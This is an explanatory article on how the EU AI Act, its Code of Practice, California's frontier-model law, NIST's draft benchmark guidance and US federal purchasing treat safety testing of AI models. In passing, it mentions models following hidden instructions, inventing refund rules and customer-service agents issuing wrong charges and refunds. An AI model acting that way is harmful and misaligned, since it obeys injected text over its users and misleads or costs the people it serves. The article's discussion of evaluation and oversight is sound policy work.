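The EU AI Act presumes that a model may pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold, and may consider benchmark results among other evidence. Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, and to conduct and document adversarial testing.

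The Act doesn't name a common test, although it uses the word "standardised". Annex XI requires providers to document evaluation results, which can be based on public protocols and tools or on other methods. A provider can therefore meet the documentation duty with private tests. It must show the documents on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

Companies that build products on a model have a right to information about its capabilities and limitations. Annex XII lists the information they must receive, such as the model's intended tasks, the formats it accepts and details of its training data. The list doesn't include safety scores, so an airline that builds a refund agent on the model could receive every required item without learning how often the model follows hidden instructions.

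The Code of Practice is more specific about methods. It mentions benchmarks alongside question sets, red-teaming, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people do harm, but leaves the signatory to choose suitable methods. The six benchmarks in *Bench-2-CoP* would not be suitable on their own.

The Code also connects tests to releases. A signatory has to define in advance what level of systemic risk it will accept, and may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable. It must also use independent evaluators, unless it can't find qualified ones or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. It reports its reasons and results to the AI Office in a Model Report. This lets a regulator see decisions like the one about GPT-6.1 Astra, but the developer still writes the criteria, so two signatories with identical results could reach different decisions.

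The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine providers on August 2, 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had the power to fine for only about two months, so it has had little time to establish through cases what counts as state-of-the-art testing.

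### Disclosure and outside evaluators in the United States

California's Act took effect in January 2026. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could truthfully report that no outside evaluators were involved, because the Act doesn't require an independent audit. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes some harms that buyers may worry about, such as an airline losing a lot of money because a model often invents refund rules.

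In September 2026, 22 scientists and other experts, including senior figures at Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, called on policymakers to place auditors in AI companies and set concrete safety requirements, PYMNTS reports. Anthropic and OpenAI also pledged that month to accept embedded outside evaluators. These evaluators might be able to see the non-public results that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, but access alone doesn't commit anyone to run a particular test or publish its scores.

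### What NIST's draft says about robustness

The US standards institute NIST is writing guidance on how to run benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2. It released an initial public draft on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31. In June its website still listed the document as a draft, and a limited search found no final version. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as voluntary and preliminary. They cover choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results, and are meant mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, deploy or independently evaluate AI systems.

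The draft concentrates on capability, but its introduction, as quoted in Princeton University's comment, says that many practices "also apply to evaluating other behavioral properties of models (e.g. robustness)". The draft's glossary takes its definition of robustness from the same international standard as NIST's risk framework. Evaluators can therefore use much of the advice to test robustness, but measuring only capability still fits the document's main purpose.

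Several of the practices would make safety results more useful. The draft identifies measuring worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice, suggests that evaluators consider reporting results for individual questions as well as totals, and encourages them to release transcripts. The Princeton researchers argue that transcripts are essential for checking whether agents followed the rules. They had a language model check customer-service transcripts against set rules, and it found wrong charges and refunds that final accuracy scores alone would not have revealed.

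They also want evaluators to tie their claims to how people will use a system. An agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist an employee who checks its work, but not to work alone. A buyer could apply this advice now, since it requires no new benchmark.

Other official guidance has a similar focus. In July 2026 NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published best practices for evaluation that leave out red-teaming (including automated refusal tests), tests of agents, and the interpretation of results. For agents, the document refers readers to other sources, including NIST's draft and the Princeton study of reliability. An evaluator who follows it will therefore get no specific advice on many of the tests that matter most for safety, though these limits are reasonable for a single document, since agent tests raise extra problems, such as isolating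 the agent.

### Do buyers require safety scores?

Public purchasing could make comparable scores common without a new law, because a large buyer can require the same test from every bidder. In a step towards more systematic evaluation by the US government, NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* announces an agreement between its AI centre, CAISI, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which provides purchasing services to federal agencies. The agreement supports USAi, a platform that agencies use to try out and buy AI tools. GSA says CAISI will help it choose and interpret benchmarks and test models in real federal work.

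Guidance on choosing benchmarks does not require bidders to meet a minimum safety score. A limited search found no public tender or company purchasing policy that requires an AILuminate grade, a HELM Safety score or anything similar. Some buyers may have such requirements in private contracts, many of which are confidential.

A contract that requires a minimum safety grade would need precise wording. "At least Good on AILuminate" doesn't specify which year's standard applies or whether the grade can depend on a filter that isn't part of the product. The contract would need to name the test version and the exact system to be delivered, and require a new test if the supplier changes the model or its system prompt. A buyer of an agent would also have to add its own tests, because AILuminate wouldn't show whether the agent sends refunds to the wrong people.
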